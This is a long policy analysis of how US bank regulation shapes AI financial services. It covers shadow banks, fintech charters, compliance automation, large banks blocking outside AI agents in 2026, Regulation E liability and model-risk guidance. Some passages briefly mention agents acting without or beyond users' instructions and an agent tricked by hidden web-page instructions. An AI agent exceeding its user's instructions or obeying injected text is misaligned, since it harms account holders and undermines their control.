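The best evidence that heavier rules can push business away from banks comes from American mortgages, which Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru studied in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018). They define shadow banks as lenders that do not take deposits, and count one as fintech if nearly all of its application process is online. Shadow banks' share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

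That alone doesn't show why. Regulation of banks became stricter after 2008, but online lending also improved, and both could have produced the same trend. The four economists therefore compared places where local banks felt the new burdens more with places where they felt them less. They looked at four burdens:

- Banks had to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.
- New capital rules made it more expensive to own the right to collect payments on other lenders' mortgages.
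- Some banks faced large lawsuits over earlier mortgages.
- Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator with a lenient reputation, and the OCC took over many of its lenders.

In each comparison, banks cut back more where the burden was heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. The economists then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate that regulation accounted for roughly 60 percent of the shadow banks' growth and technology for 30 percent. Fintech lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, or about $300 a year on a $200,000 loan, apparently because borrowers would pay for convenience.

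The local comparisons are more reliable than the percentages, which depend on the model's assumptions. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, which describes a 2017 draft, attributes up to 55 percent of the growth to regulation and 35 percent to technology. The 55 percent figure is close enough to 60 percent for the main result to hold, but 60 percent is an estimate rather than a measurement.

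For AI services, the type of regulation that pushed lending to shadow banks matters more. Capital requirements and lawsuits make it expensive to hold loans, which a debt-advice chatbot does not do. The study does not isolate the cost of compliance staff or documentation. The shadow banks also had buyers for their loans. According to Chicago Booth, the fintech lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that support the market for standard mortgages.

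Later research supports the first finding but limits its scope. In *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (2021), Irani, Iyer and colleagues found that American banks short of capital kept less of the corporate loans they took part in, and that non-banks took on more. In a later paper, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues distinguish mortgages that lenders sell from those they keep. After accounting for this difference, they find that disruptions in the market for sold mortgages affect lending much more than changes in banks' capital requirements do. Non-banks can take over a product quickly if someone else will buy the loans they make.

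Personal loans partly meet that condition, since lenders such as Upstart pass many of theirs to banks and investors. Bill payment does not meet it, because customers need their money to stay somewhere safe. The mortgage record therefore supports the case for newcomers best in consumer credit, and provides little evidence about agents that move money.

### Getting a charter

The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) counts seven approvals of new national banks in 2025 and 14 in 2026 up to August 5. At least six more followed by late September. From 2011 to 2024 the agency approved 25 in total. The OCC's count is slightly uncertain because its table does not specify whether it includes state trust companies that convert to a national charter. Three of the five firms approved in December 2025 were such conversions, according to Orrick's *OCC conditionally approves five bank charter applications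 focused on digital assets* (2025).

The technology-led firms that have received conditional approval include:

| Type of national bank | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-service, able to take deposits and lend | Erebor | Nubank, VALT, Mercury, Upstart, Revolut, OpenReserve |
| Trust bank, mostly for holding digital assets | Circle, Ripple, BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets, Paxos | Bridge (owned by Stripe), Crypto.com, Coinbase, Laser Digital, World Liberty Financial, Bastion, Agora, Catena Labs |

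Most of these charters have little to do with consumer AI services. Trust banks look after assets and generally do not take insured deposits. *OCC OKs three digital asset firms for trust bank charters* (Lucy, 2026) reports that even Catena Labs, which set out to build a financial institution for AI agents, got its charter for digital asset custody. In the top row, Erebor and VALT mainly serve businesses. Nubank, Revolut and Upstart are the closest to ordinary consumers, and Mercury plans some lending to individuals.

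Conditional approval lets a firm organise a bank but not open it. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced that one full-service national bank had received final approval and opened, the first in five years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC's Recent Charter Approvals Signal Momentum for Digital-Asset Bank Charters* (2026) reported the same month that BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos were still waiting for final approval eight months after receiving conditional approval.

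The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1382* (2026) requires Upstart, a newcomer, to put at least $404.1 million of capital into the bank. For the first three years, the bank's core capital must equal at least 12 percent of its assets, so $404.1 million supports about $3.4 billion of assets. An established bank counts as well capitalised on this measure at 5 percent, so it could support about $8.1 billion with the same capital. Upstart doesn't spend this capital, which can fund loans, but its shareholders have to leave it in the bank.

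Before it opens, Upstart also needs finished policies on money laundering, credit risk and model risk management, an outside auditor, and an independent security test. Then for three years it must give 60 days' notice of any material change to its products and wait for the OCC to state that it has no objection. A company that releases new AI features every few weeks may mind this more than the capital requirement. *Revolut wins US charter with limits on four products* (Lucy, 2026) reports that Revolut, a British digital bank, received a charter with separate sign-offs for four product lines, a condition that advisers called unlike those in other approvals.

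A charter therefore brings the full burden that the newcomer had avoided, and somewhat more for a few years. Upstart still wants one. In its announcement of the approval, Upstart (2026) said it expects the charter to simplify operations, regulation and financing for itself and the partners that fund its loans. Wolters Kluwer's *The Fintech Landscape in 2026* (2026) also describes charter applications as a response to fintechs' dependence on a small number of sponsor banks. If renting worked as well as its supporters suggest, firms that already have willing partners would have less reason to tie up hundreds of millions of dollars to stop renting.

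Bunq's failed application shows that a banking record in one country does not always win a charter in another. The Dutch digital bank has operated under Dutch supervision since 2015, but the OCC refused it an American charter in August 2026 (*Corporate Decision #1384*, 2026). Bunq had offered $50 million in capital, later $58.3 million, without properly explaining where the money would come from. It planned to lend mainly through unsecured credit cards, but none of its proposed managers or directors had experience with them. The proposed chief executive planned to work part-time and spend most of the year outside the United States. After the refusals of Bunq and Wise, Prescott Ford, a former OCC examiner, told S&P Global that "it's not going to be a rubber stamp approval".

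AI companies would have an extra difficulty owning a full-service bank. The owner generally becomes a bank holding company, which is supervised by the Federal Reserve and barred from most business unrelated to finance. Selling a general-purpose chatbot would be hard to reconcile with that restriction. Owners of industrial banks, which Utah and Nevada charter, avoid it, as do owners of credit card banks, the type Mission Lane has applied for. PayPal has applied for an industrial bank in Utah, and the online lender Upgrade has applied for one in Nevada, which it wants to use alongside its partner banks (PYMNTS's *Upgrade Joins New Wave of FinTechs Seeking Bank Charters* (2026)).

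Buying a bank is a quicker way to get a charter, when it works. SmartBiz, an online lender to small businesses, did this in 2025. But the buyer also takes on the bank's existing problems.

Timing may decide who can use this route. The OCC received 40 applications in 18 months and says it has often decided within 120 days. PYMNTS's *OCC Charter Backlog Could Leave Late FinTech Applicants Behind* (2026) warns that the number of applications, limited staff and the 2028 election could keep late applicants from getting charters. It suggests that established banks might gain most, because a fintech still waiting for a charter has to partner with one. But some new banks may also become sponsors. Lucy's *New on-chain bank receives conditional OCC approval* (2026) reports that OpenReserve, founded by former executives of the fintech MoneyLion, plans to offer banking services to other firms. More competition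 among sponsors should make renting compliance cheaper.

### Automating the work

Much compliance work consists of reading, comparing and writing, which language models do well. In monitoring for money laundering, for example, software flags activity that matches a rule, such as several cash deposits just below a bank's $10,000 reporting threshold. An analyst then looks up the customer's history, decides whether there is an innocent explanation, writes a note, and either closes the alert or drafts a report to the government. A model can collect the history, propose a decision and write the draft, so the analyst only has to check the result. For identity checks, AI can compare a face with a passport photo and work out whether a customer with a common name is the person on a sanctions list.

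Leela, a startup that raised $4.8 million, wants to automate most of the compliance process. PYMNTS's *Leela CEO Says AI Can Give FinTechs a 10-Person Compliance Team* (2026) reports that Leela turned one early customer's 40 compliance policies into 262 specific obligations. AI agents then do the work, such as reviewing fraud and handling complaints, and draft suspicious activity reports for a person to review.

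If AI cut the cost of building a compliance department from $5 million to $2 million a year, the newcomer would break even at 200,000 customers, and building would become cheaper than renting above 375,000. But in the St. Louis Fed's survey of community banks, staff made up a little over 60 percent of compliance spending. At that share, the newcomer would spend about $3 million of its $5 million on staff, so reaching $2 million would mean replacing all of them with free software. Halving staff costs is more plausible, but would only reduce the total to about $3.5 million.

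| What AI does | Yearly cost of building | Newcomer breaks even at | Building beats renting above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 million | 500,000 customers | 1.125 million customers |
| Halves staff costs | $3.5 million | 350,000 customers | 750,000 customers |
| Replaces all staff for free | $2 million | 200,000 customers | 375,000 customers |

Some of the people responsible for compliance are hard to remove, however much a firm spends. The letter approving Upstart's bank names ten executives, directors and organisers, including a chief risk officer and an officer responsible for money-laundering compliance, and the OCC has to clear any replacement. AI may let these officers work with smaller teams, but regulators still want a person they can hold responsible.

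Most of the case for automation comes from people who sell it or invest in it, so their admissions deserve more weight than their forecasts. Shruti Batra and Amias Gerety work at QED Investors, a venture capital firm that backs fintechs, but in *A New Era in Compliance* they list what current products lack.

They estimate that the industry spends nearly $60 billion a year on fighting financial crime, but they think most AI products still fall short of what regulators expect. A language model can give different answers to the same case, which makes its decisions hard to audit. Its explanation may be plausible without showing how it applied the firm's written policies. Staff can also change a prompt in minutes without the testing that a bank would require for a change to a model. The system's designers count on a reviewer to stay alert, but a reviewer who sees it get most cases right may stop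 checking.

A useful test of automated compliance would give the same old alerts to the AI and to experienced analysts, and count the real cases that each missed. Hours saved and policies processed are poor measures of success, because a system that closed every alert would score well on both. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, came closer to a useful test in Project Aurora (2023). The bank hid money laundering in artificial payment data and found that machine learning detected more of it than conventional rules did, with fewer false alarms. Pooling data from several institutions helped considerably, but a lone startup cannot do that by buying software. The project measured detection rather than cost, so its results don't show how many analysts a newcomer could do without.

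### When banks automate too

Banks can buy the same tools. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products, says financial institutions already use AI for fraud detection, money-laundering monitoring and compliance surveillance. Banks can also test a new system on years of old alerts with known outcomes, which a new firm does not have.

Suppose AI cuts every compliance cost in the model by 60 percent. The newcomer's department then costs $2 million a year and the bank's addition $0.2 million. The newcomer breaks even at 200,000 customers and the bank at 20,000, so the newcomer still needs ten times as many. But the gap in yearly cost shrinks from $4.5 million to $1.8 million, which is far easier for a startup to raise. The same percentage cut saves the newcomer more money because its costs were higher to begin with.

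AI does not necessarily help fintechs become independent of banks. If the sponsor's costs also fall by 60 percent and it passes on the saving, its fee drops to $1.60 per customer and the link costs $0.2 million a year. The point above which building is cheaper than renting then returns to 1.125 million customers. It falls to 375,000 only if AI makes building cheaper while renting costs as much as before, and sponsor banks that compete for fintechs would have trouble keeping their prices that high.

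## The case that control of customer accounts matters more

Renting a charter, sticking to lightly regulated advice and automating the paperwork all help a newcomer satisfy regulators, but none of them gives its AI agent access to a customer's account at JPMorgan Chase. To pay off a store card, a debt assistant has to take the money from wherever the customer keeps it, and in October 2026 several of the largest American banks said that outside agents could not do that.

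On the third view, the firm that holds an account decides what other firms' AI may do with it. An AI company could be licensed in every state and keep faultless records, yet be unable to pay a customer's bill if the bank refused access. Incumbents would keep the riskiest services, as they would under the compliance argument, but the advantage would go to the banks that hold the most customer money, whether or not they have the best compliance controls.

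### The restrictions of autumn 2026

Meta launched Muse, an AI personal assistant, in September. Amazon blocked it from its marketplace that month, saying Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. A group of global banks also warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, as Revell reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026).

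JPMorgan announced its own refusal with its third-quarter results in mid-October. According to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the bank will not let unvetted outside agents into its systems, and Dimon warned of "rogue agents". Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) adds that JPMorgan is building its own tools to protect customers and will keep outside agents out until the tools are ready.

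Other firms followed within days. On October 14, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that the bank was working out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and that a human should approve money leaving an account. The bank is limiting agents' access in the meantime. Citi does not let third-party agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) also lists the broker Charles Schwab among the firms tightening their controls. By October 19, *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a common position that outside agents may see customers' accounts but may not move money on their own.

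On October 22, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that major banks were finding unvetted agents inside customer accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a password, which most banks forbid. But Mills's unnamed sources also described agents that phoned call centres or appeared to act without instructions. They said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. The bank's spokesperson said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

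An assistant that logs in with its owner's password is unvetted but not rogue, so both descriptions can be true. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said that many cases were just customers sharing their passwords. The evidence that agents disobeyed their users is weaker. According to Mills, many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed what an agent did, so they would have difficulty knowing that it acted alone. The CBS report gives no count of cases or of money lost.

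In November the restrictions reached credit cards. The Wall Street Journal reported on the 13th that JPMorgan was stopping AI agents from shopping with card numbers that customers had given them. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi, according to PYMNTS's summary of the Journal's story, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

The following week, Citi, PNC and Citizens joined JPMorgan and Bank of America in adopting terms that make customers responsible for what outside agents do in their accounts, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). Citi's terms also cover hacking, so if an AI company leaks a customer's password, the customer is liable for what the thieves do with it. Customers who use Citi's own agents do not have this liability.

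The new terms soon drew regulators' attention, PYMNTS reported on December 7 in *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026). A day later, its *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Rohit Chopra, a former CFPB director who now runs California's consumer agency, had already announced in August that the agency would investigate how businesses use AI and chatbots, according to Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026). Federal law limits what a state can demand of a national bank, so it is uncertain how far California can go.

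### What outside services can still do

| What the outside service wants to do | Position at the large banks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Read balances and transactions through an approved connection | Most allow it or are moving that way |
| Log in with the customer's password | Citi, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley block it |
| Transfer money or pay bills from the account | JPMorgan and Citi refuse; Bank of America restricts it |
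| Pay a shop with the customer's card number | JPMorgan blocks it; agents already use some other banks' cards |

Budgeting apps such as Quicken have had read-only access to customer accounts for years. That access is enough for a service that explains and advises, such as ChatGPT's finance service, but the bank still chooses who gets it. Citi told Retail Banker International that customers can share data with "certain Citi-approved open banking providers", so even a newcomer that doesn't move money needs a connection that Citi accepts.

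Companies and customers can get around the card block. Stripe, a payments company, issues single-use virtual cards so that agents' purchases go through. PYMNTS reports that merchants dislike this because the virtual cards count as commercial cards, which cost them more to accept. Customers can also switch to one of the smaller banks that are giving agents access to accounts, which Yang describes in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. But redirecting a salary and every regular bill is a lot of trouble just to use an app.

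The blocks also depend on the banks' ability to detect agents. An agent that runs in a browser on the customer's own laptop, with the right password, looks much like the customer. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders made a similar point at a conference in June, saying that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer. The banks therefore have less control in practice than their announcements suggest. However, an AI company that wants millions of users can hardly build a business on evading JPMorgan's security team, so the blocks probably deter large newcomers more than hobbyists.

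### Who pays when an agent makes an unwanted transfer

Suppose a customer gives an AI assistant the password to a current account and asks it to pay $500 off a car loan. The assistant pays $5,000, and the customer wants the money back.

The customer first has to show that Regulation E covers this kind of problem. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) points out that the regulation's list of errors includes both unauthorised transfers and incorrect ones. The bank sent the exact amount it was told to send, so it can argue that the transfer was not incorrect. The customer's better argument is that the transfer was unauthorised. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the disputed money in the meantime.

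The next question is whether the customer gave someone else access. If the company behind the assistant counts as a person under the regulation, the rule on shared passwords probably leaves the customer liable for the whole $5,000. Otherwise, that rule may not apply.

Finally, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised. The bank's log shows that someone entered the correct password, but not whether the customer shared it or a thief stole it. The bank also has no record of the conversation in which the customer typed "$500". Panelists at a November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company that large banks own, discussed how banks could verify what a customer had delegated. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper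 authorised.

Small changes in the facts can move the loss from one party to another:

| What happened | Probable treatment under Regulation E | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a vague instruction badly | Authorised | Customer |
| The agent exceeded a clear instruction | Authorised, if the AI company counts as a person | Customer, but open to challenge |
| The customer told the bank to stop the agent, and it paid again | Unauthorised | Bank |
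| Thieves stole the password from the AI company | Unauthorised | Bank, apart from the customer's capped share |
| A criminal tricked the agent with hidden instructions on a web page | Unsettled | Disputed |

Citi's new terms look weakest when a password is stolen. The customer never gave the thieves access, so Regulation E's liability cap should still apply, and a court might refuse to enforce the hacking clause. But many customers who read the clause will assume they have no claim.

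People who work on fraud do not agree on who should pay either. Digital Transactions reports a survey by Darwinium, a fraud prevention vendor, which asked fraud and risk leaders who is responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong. The AI provider was chosen by 39 percent, the customer by 20 percent, the merchant by 14 percent and the bank by 11 percent. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the courts to become involved.

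Liability is not an obvious reason for a bank to block agents. If customers already bear the cost of their agents' mistakes, as the Consumer Bankers Association thinks they may, the bank has less to fear from letting agents in. If banks have to pay, the new terms give them little protection. Blocking makes most sense for a bank that doesn't know who would have to pay. It also spares the bank some costs that arise either way. The association expects customers to go to their bank for help and compensation whoever is at fault, and if agents multiply the number of transactions, complaints will grow too.

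Concerns about liability also predate Muse's release, so banks did not invent them in response to it. In May, according to the newsletter ai4fis, JPMorgan's payments team described its approach to shopping agents as "pretty quiet" until someone had settled the liability arrangements. The newsletter also reports that the Financial Data Exchange, an industry standards body, had found that the rules for apps' access to accounts assume a human is in charge.

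### The money in idle accounts

Banks had another reason to worry about Muse. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. According to Albu, a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, puts the average interest rate on American checking accounts at 0.1 percent. An agent could automatically move spare cash to accounts that pay between 3.3 and 5 percent.

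A household with $5,000 it doesn't need this month would then earn $165 to $250 a year in interest instead of $5. If the bank had to pay 3 percent to keep the money, that would cost it $150 a year. In the earlier break-even model, a bill-paying service brought in $10 per customer, so a bank with those figures would have to sell the service to 15 customers to make up for one who started earning interest.

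JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 percent on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the banks' combined annual earnings. That figure is more an upper limit than a forecast, because much of the money belongs to businesses and households need some of theirs for upcoming bills. A consultant at Simon-Kucher suggests that banks could also respond by offering slightly more interest or better loyalty schemes.

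Apollo's economist presents this as a danger to the wider financial system, because banks use cheap deposits to fund loans. That may be right, and it would give regulators their own reason to welcome the blocks, as Albu reports they privately have. But most of what the banks would lose is interest that their customers would gain, so a rule that protects cheap funding comes at the expense of people who leave money in accounts that pay little interest.

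The blocks only partly prevent this. An assistant with read-only access can notice the idle $5,000, suggest a better account and send the customer a link. The customer still has to open the account and transfer the money, and many will put it off. Banks benefit from that delay, which only an agent that can move money removes.

### The open-banking rule

Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gave consumers a right to their financial data. The Act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. An AI company that collects account data at a customer's request could plausibly claim to be a representative, though Congress was thinking of people and firms.

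The right had little practical effect until October 2024, when the CFPB issued a rule requiring banks, card issuers and some payment apps to share data with outside firms that a customer had authorised. The data included balances, two years of transactions, upcoming bills and the details needed to start a payment to or from the account. Banks had to provide it free of charge, through a dedicated connection, so that customers would not need to share passwords. The outside firm had to get clear consent, renew it every year, and collect and use only what its service reasonably needed. The largest banks were due to comply from April 2026, and the smallest were exempt.

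A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued on the day the CFPB issued the rule. Under new leadership in 2025, the CFPB agreed with them that the rule was unlawful, then decided to rewrite it. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing the 2024 version until it finished the rewrite.

The rewrite reopened the question of fees. JPMorgan had already demanded payment in 2025 from Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, and the dispute ended in an agreement for paid access. According to PYMNTS, JPMorgan had found that only 13 percent of the data requests it received came from customers making transactions. A bank can reasonably object to paying for servers that mostly answer automated requests. But a debt assistant is useful partly because it checks balances while its user is doing something else, so a request without a transaction is not necessarily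 wasteful.

Data fees paid to competing banks could hurt newcomers more than compliance costs do. The read-only service in the earlier model earned $4 per customer and broke even at 625,000 customers. An annual data fee of $1 per customer would raise that to about 833,000. With a $4 fee, the service could never break even, no matter how many customers it had or how little it spent on compliance.

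In early August 2026, the Trump administration was reviewing the CFPB's new open-banking proposal (Berry, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*, 2026). Experts expected either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on how the proposal treated fees (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026). A proposal isn't binding until the agency takes comments and issues a final rule. Meanwhile, banks share data mainly under private contracts with negotiated prices and conditions.

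Even the 2024 rule would not have overturned the October blocks. It covered reading data, which banks mostly allow already, and did not require them to let anyone log in and make a transfer. It came closest to allowing transfers by covering payment details, since a firm with an account number and the customer's consent can ask its own bank to pull money through the ordinary payment system. But a bank could supply a substitute number, and could refuse access altogether if it had reasonable security concerns. An AI company with a fully valid claim under section 1033 could have seen the store card balance but would have had no right to operate the customer's account.

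### Separating compliance from market power

British law limits banks' control over access to customer accounts. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must let a licensed payment firm start payments from a customer's account if the customer agrees. The bank can refuse only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access, and must report the refusal to the FCA. If a payment goes wrong, the bank refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from the payment firm if that firm was at fault. The customer normally still has to approve each payment with the bank, so an AI agent can prepare a payment more easily than it can complete one alone. But a licence in Britain gives a newcomer a right of access, while a newcomer in the United States can hold every available licence and still need the bank's permission. The value of compliance capacity therefore depends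 partly on whether the law makes banks give licensed firms access to customer accounts.

American banks can cite real duties to justify blocking AI agents. They must refund unauthorised transfers, watch for money laundering and protect customers' data, and examiners would soon question a bank that let unknown software empty accounts. A cautious compliance department would recommend the same block as an executive who wanted to protect low-interest deposits. JPMorgan's word "unvetted" also implies that an agent could pass vetting. If banks admit agents that have good logs, security tests and insurance, compliance capacity will still decide whether a newcomer gets access, but the bank assessing it will also be its competitor.

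Some of the banks' actions fit one motive better than the other. JPMorgan's card block does not protect deposits and costs the bank its share of the fee on each lost purchase, which suggests that it takes the security risk seriously. The smaller banks' choices are evidence against the idea that the law requires a block, since Regulation E applies to them too. These banks also have fewer cheap deposits to lose and more customers to gain. Citi's exemption for its own agents fits either motive, because Citi can test its own software but also profits from making outside agents look riskier.

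This case will be easier to judge when agents can prove who they are, record what the customer asked for and have a company behind them that accepts liability. Work on this has started. Bank of America is talking to agent providers about how customers can trace money that an agent has moved, and Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, says some of the banks blocking agents are helping to design an official means of access for Meta's agent. The Consumer Bankers Association has suggested private rules, like those of the card networks, that would bind AI developers, merchants and banks. Such rules could settle liability without legislation from Congress, but banks would have a large say in who qualifies. Meta can negotiate for access because it has an enormous number of users, while a startup with equally good controls may not get the chance.

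If banks keep refusing agents that meet all these conditions, liability will no longer explain the refusals. A bank is probably protecting its deposits if it lets a vetted agent pay an unfamiliar online shop but not move a customer's spare cash to that customer's own savings account at another bank. The savings transfer is usually less open to fraud than the payment to the shop.

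## Whether bank model rules help or slow AI deployment

Before a large American bank can use a new AI model on its customers, the bank's own validators usually have to approve it. These are mostly statisticians and risk specialists who look for faults in the model. Some people see them as an advantage for banks, since a startup would need years to build such a team. Others blame them for making banks slow, because a startup can release the same model as soon as its engineers are happy with it.

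Bank model validators developed their methods on models such as credit scores. The methods work well on those models but much less well on chatbots, and in April 2026 federal regulators left chatbots and AI agents out of their new guidance on bank models.

### How a bank validates a credit model

Suppose a bank wants to use machine learning to decide on personal loans. Its model uses an application and a credit report to estimate the chance that the borrower will default within a year. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) on April 17, 2026, describes sound practice for such a model.

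The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a list of every model it is using or developing. A bank with hundreds of models needs the list to see which of them rely on the same data and could go wrong together.

The bank then rates the model's risk. A complicated model with patchy data is riskier than a simple one, and risk also rises with how much the bank will rely on the model. A model that decides on $2 billion of loans a year goes through the full set of checks. One that predicts how many people will visit a branch on Friday may need little more than an entry in the inventory and an occasional check.

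The developers write down what the model is for, which data they chose and how they tested it. They might train it on loans from 2021 to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024, because a model that has only memorised old borrowers will do badly on new ones. The developers should also record what the bank can't know, such as how the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Validators then review the model. Regulators call this work "effective challenge", and it requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to force a change. Suppose the model predicted that 400 of 10,000 test borrowers would default, and 500 did. If each default costs the bank $6,000, the model underestimated losses by $600,000. A validator might find that most of the error comes from borrowers with less than two years of credit history, and recommend that staff decide those applications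 themselves. The validator would also check that the reasons the bank gives refused applicants match the factors that counted against them in the model, as Regulation B requires.

A committee then approves the model, perhaps only for loans under $15,000 in the first six months. Validation usually comes before a model's first use, but under the guidance an urgent business need may justify earlier use, with limits or closer monitoring.

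After launch, the bank compares the model's forecasts with what borrowers do. A forecast of default within a year can take a year to check, so the bank also watches for earlier signs, such as missed first payments or a change in who is applying. It may decide in advance to rebuild the model if defaults are 20 percent above forecast.

A bank that buys a model from a vendor may never see the code or the training data, but regulators still want the bank to understand the design and check the results. Checking the results is quite feasible for a credit model, because the bank can run old applications through it and compare the scores with whether those borrowers later repaid.

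### The same steps for a chatbot

Now suppose the bank wants to offer customers a debt assistant built on an outside company's language model. Even the inventory is harder to keep. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) notes that a vendor may add AI to existing software in a routine update, and that employees may use AI tools nobody approved.

The risk rating is also hard to assign because the assistant has no single purpose. It might explain a late fee, then draft a hardship letter, then tell someone to stop paying a loan. Rating it by the worst thing a customer could get it to do is safest, but that makes nearly every chatbot high-risk.

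The bank can document its own instructions to the model, the documents it supplied and the filters it added. But the development record will have a large gap, because the bank generally can't document what the AI company trained the model on. Not knowing the training data also weakens the tests, since the model may have already seen the questions and answers.

A bigger problem is that a language model's output can vary. A credit model normally gives the same score each time it gets the same application, but a chatbot can answer a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, or change its answer because the customer phrased the question differently. Banks can also check a credit model's predictions against later defaults. A chatbot's answers have no similar outcome to check them against, so someone has to read the conversation and judge it.

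The bank can therefore only test a sample, and the sample has to be very large. If 1,000 test conversations contain no harmful answers, the bank can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate, p, is below about 0.3 percent:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000

With a million conversations a month, that still allows up to 3,000 harmful answers. To lower the limit to 30 a month, the bank would need 100,000 test conversations with no failures. Another AI model could grade them, but then the bank would have to validate that model too. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble what customers will ask.

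The bank's validation results apply to one version of the model, and the vendor may replace it. If the vendor releases a new version every twelve weeks and validation takes eight, customers will be using an outdated version two-thirds of the time. If validation takes twelve weeks or more, they will never have the current one. The bank can often keep an old version for a while, but eventually the vendor will withdraw it.

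Banks can get around some of this by testing the whole service instead of the model alone. For instance, the assistant could take every balance and interest rate from the bank's systems, pass questions about bankruptcy to a person, and log each conversation. Staff also need a quick way to switch it off. Testing a service like this is closer to software engineering and security testing than to statistics, and a bank's validators have no obvious advantage over the people who test models at an AI company.

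### What changed in April 2026

The joint guidance of April 2026 (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve) replaced SR 11-7, which the Fed and the OCC issued in 2011.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates | Much the same, but only if the method is "complex"; simple arithmetic and most rule-based software do not count |
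| Size of bank | No general threshold, though the FDIC applied it mainly to banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
| If a bank does not comply | Examiners often told banks to fix the gaps | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

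It was debatable whether a chatbot counted as a model, because it produces sentences rather than quantitative estimates. A footnote in the new guidance settles the question by excluding generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, however, banks are to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover. They therefore still have to control their chatbots, but now have no agreed text on how. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers have to sort out AI agents for themselves.

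The promise not to criticise banks adds little to the rules it cites, which the agencies adopted in 2021 and which already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. The Federal Reserve also notes that regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner cannot object just because a validation report is missing, but can object if the missing report helps explain a large number of bad loans. The change may matter more inside banks, where validators can no longer argue that the regulator requires their work.

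Fewer than a hundred of America's more than 4,000 banks have over $30 billion in assets, so the guidance now generally leaves out the great majority. The regulators had already begun to relax their approach to small banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that in 2025 the agency told community banks they did not have to validate their models every year.

A smaller bank can still fall under the guidance if it has many complex models or does business "outside the scope of traditional community banking". That could easily describe a sponsor bank that uses several fintechs' scoring models to make loans for them. If examiners read the exception that way, a fintech working with a small sponsor bank would face more questions about its model than an ordinary small bank would face about its own.

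The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models. The general principles in SR 26-2 still cover machine-learning credit models.

In April the agencies said they planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The request does not appear to have come out by early December. They asked similar questions in March 2021, about how banks used AI and what controls they had, according to regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021). No general federal rule on AI in banking followed. Even so, *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported worries that the regulators' questions could lead to rules that would hold back new models, suggesting that banks can become cautious well before anyone writes a rule.

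### What examiners use instead

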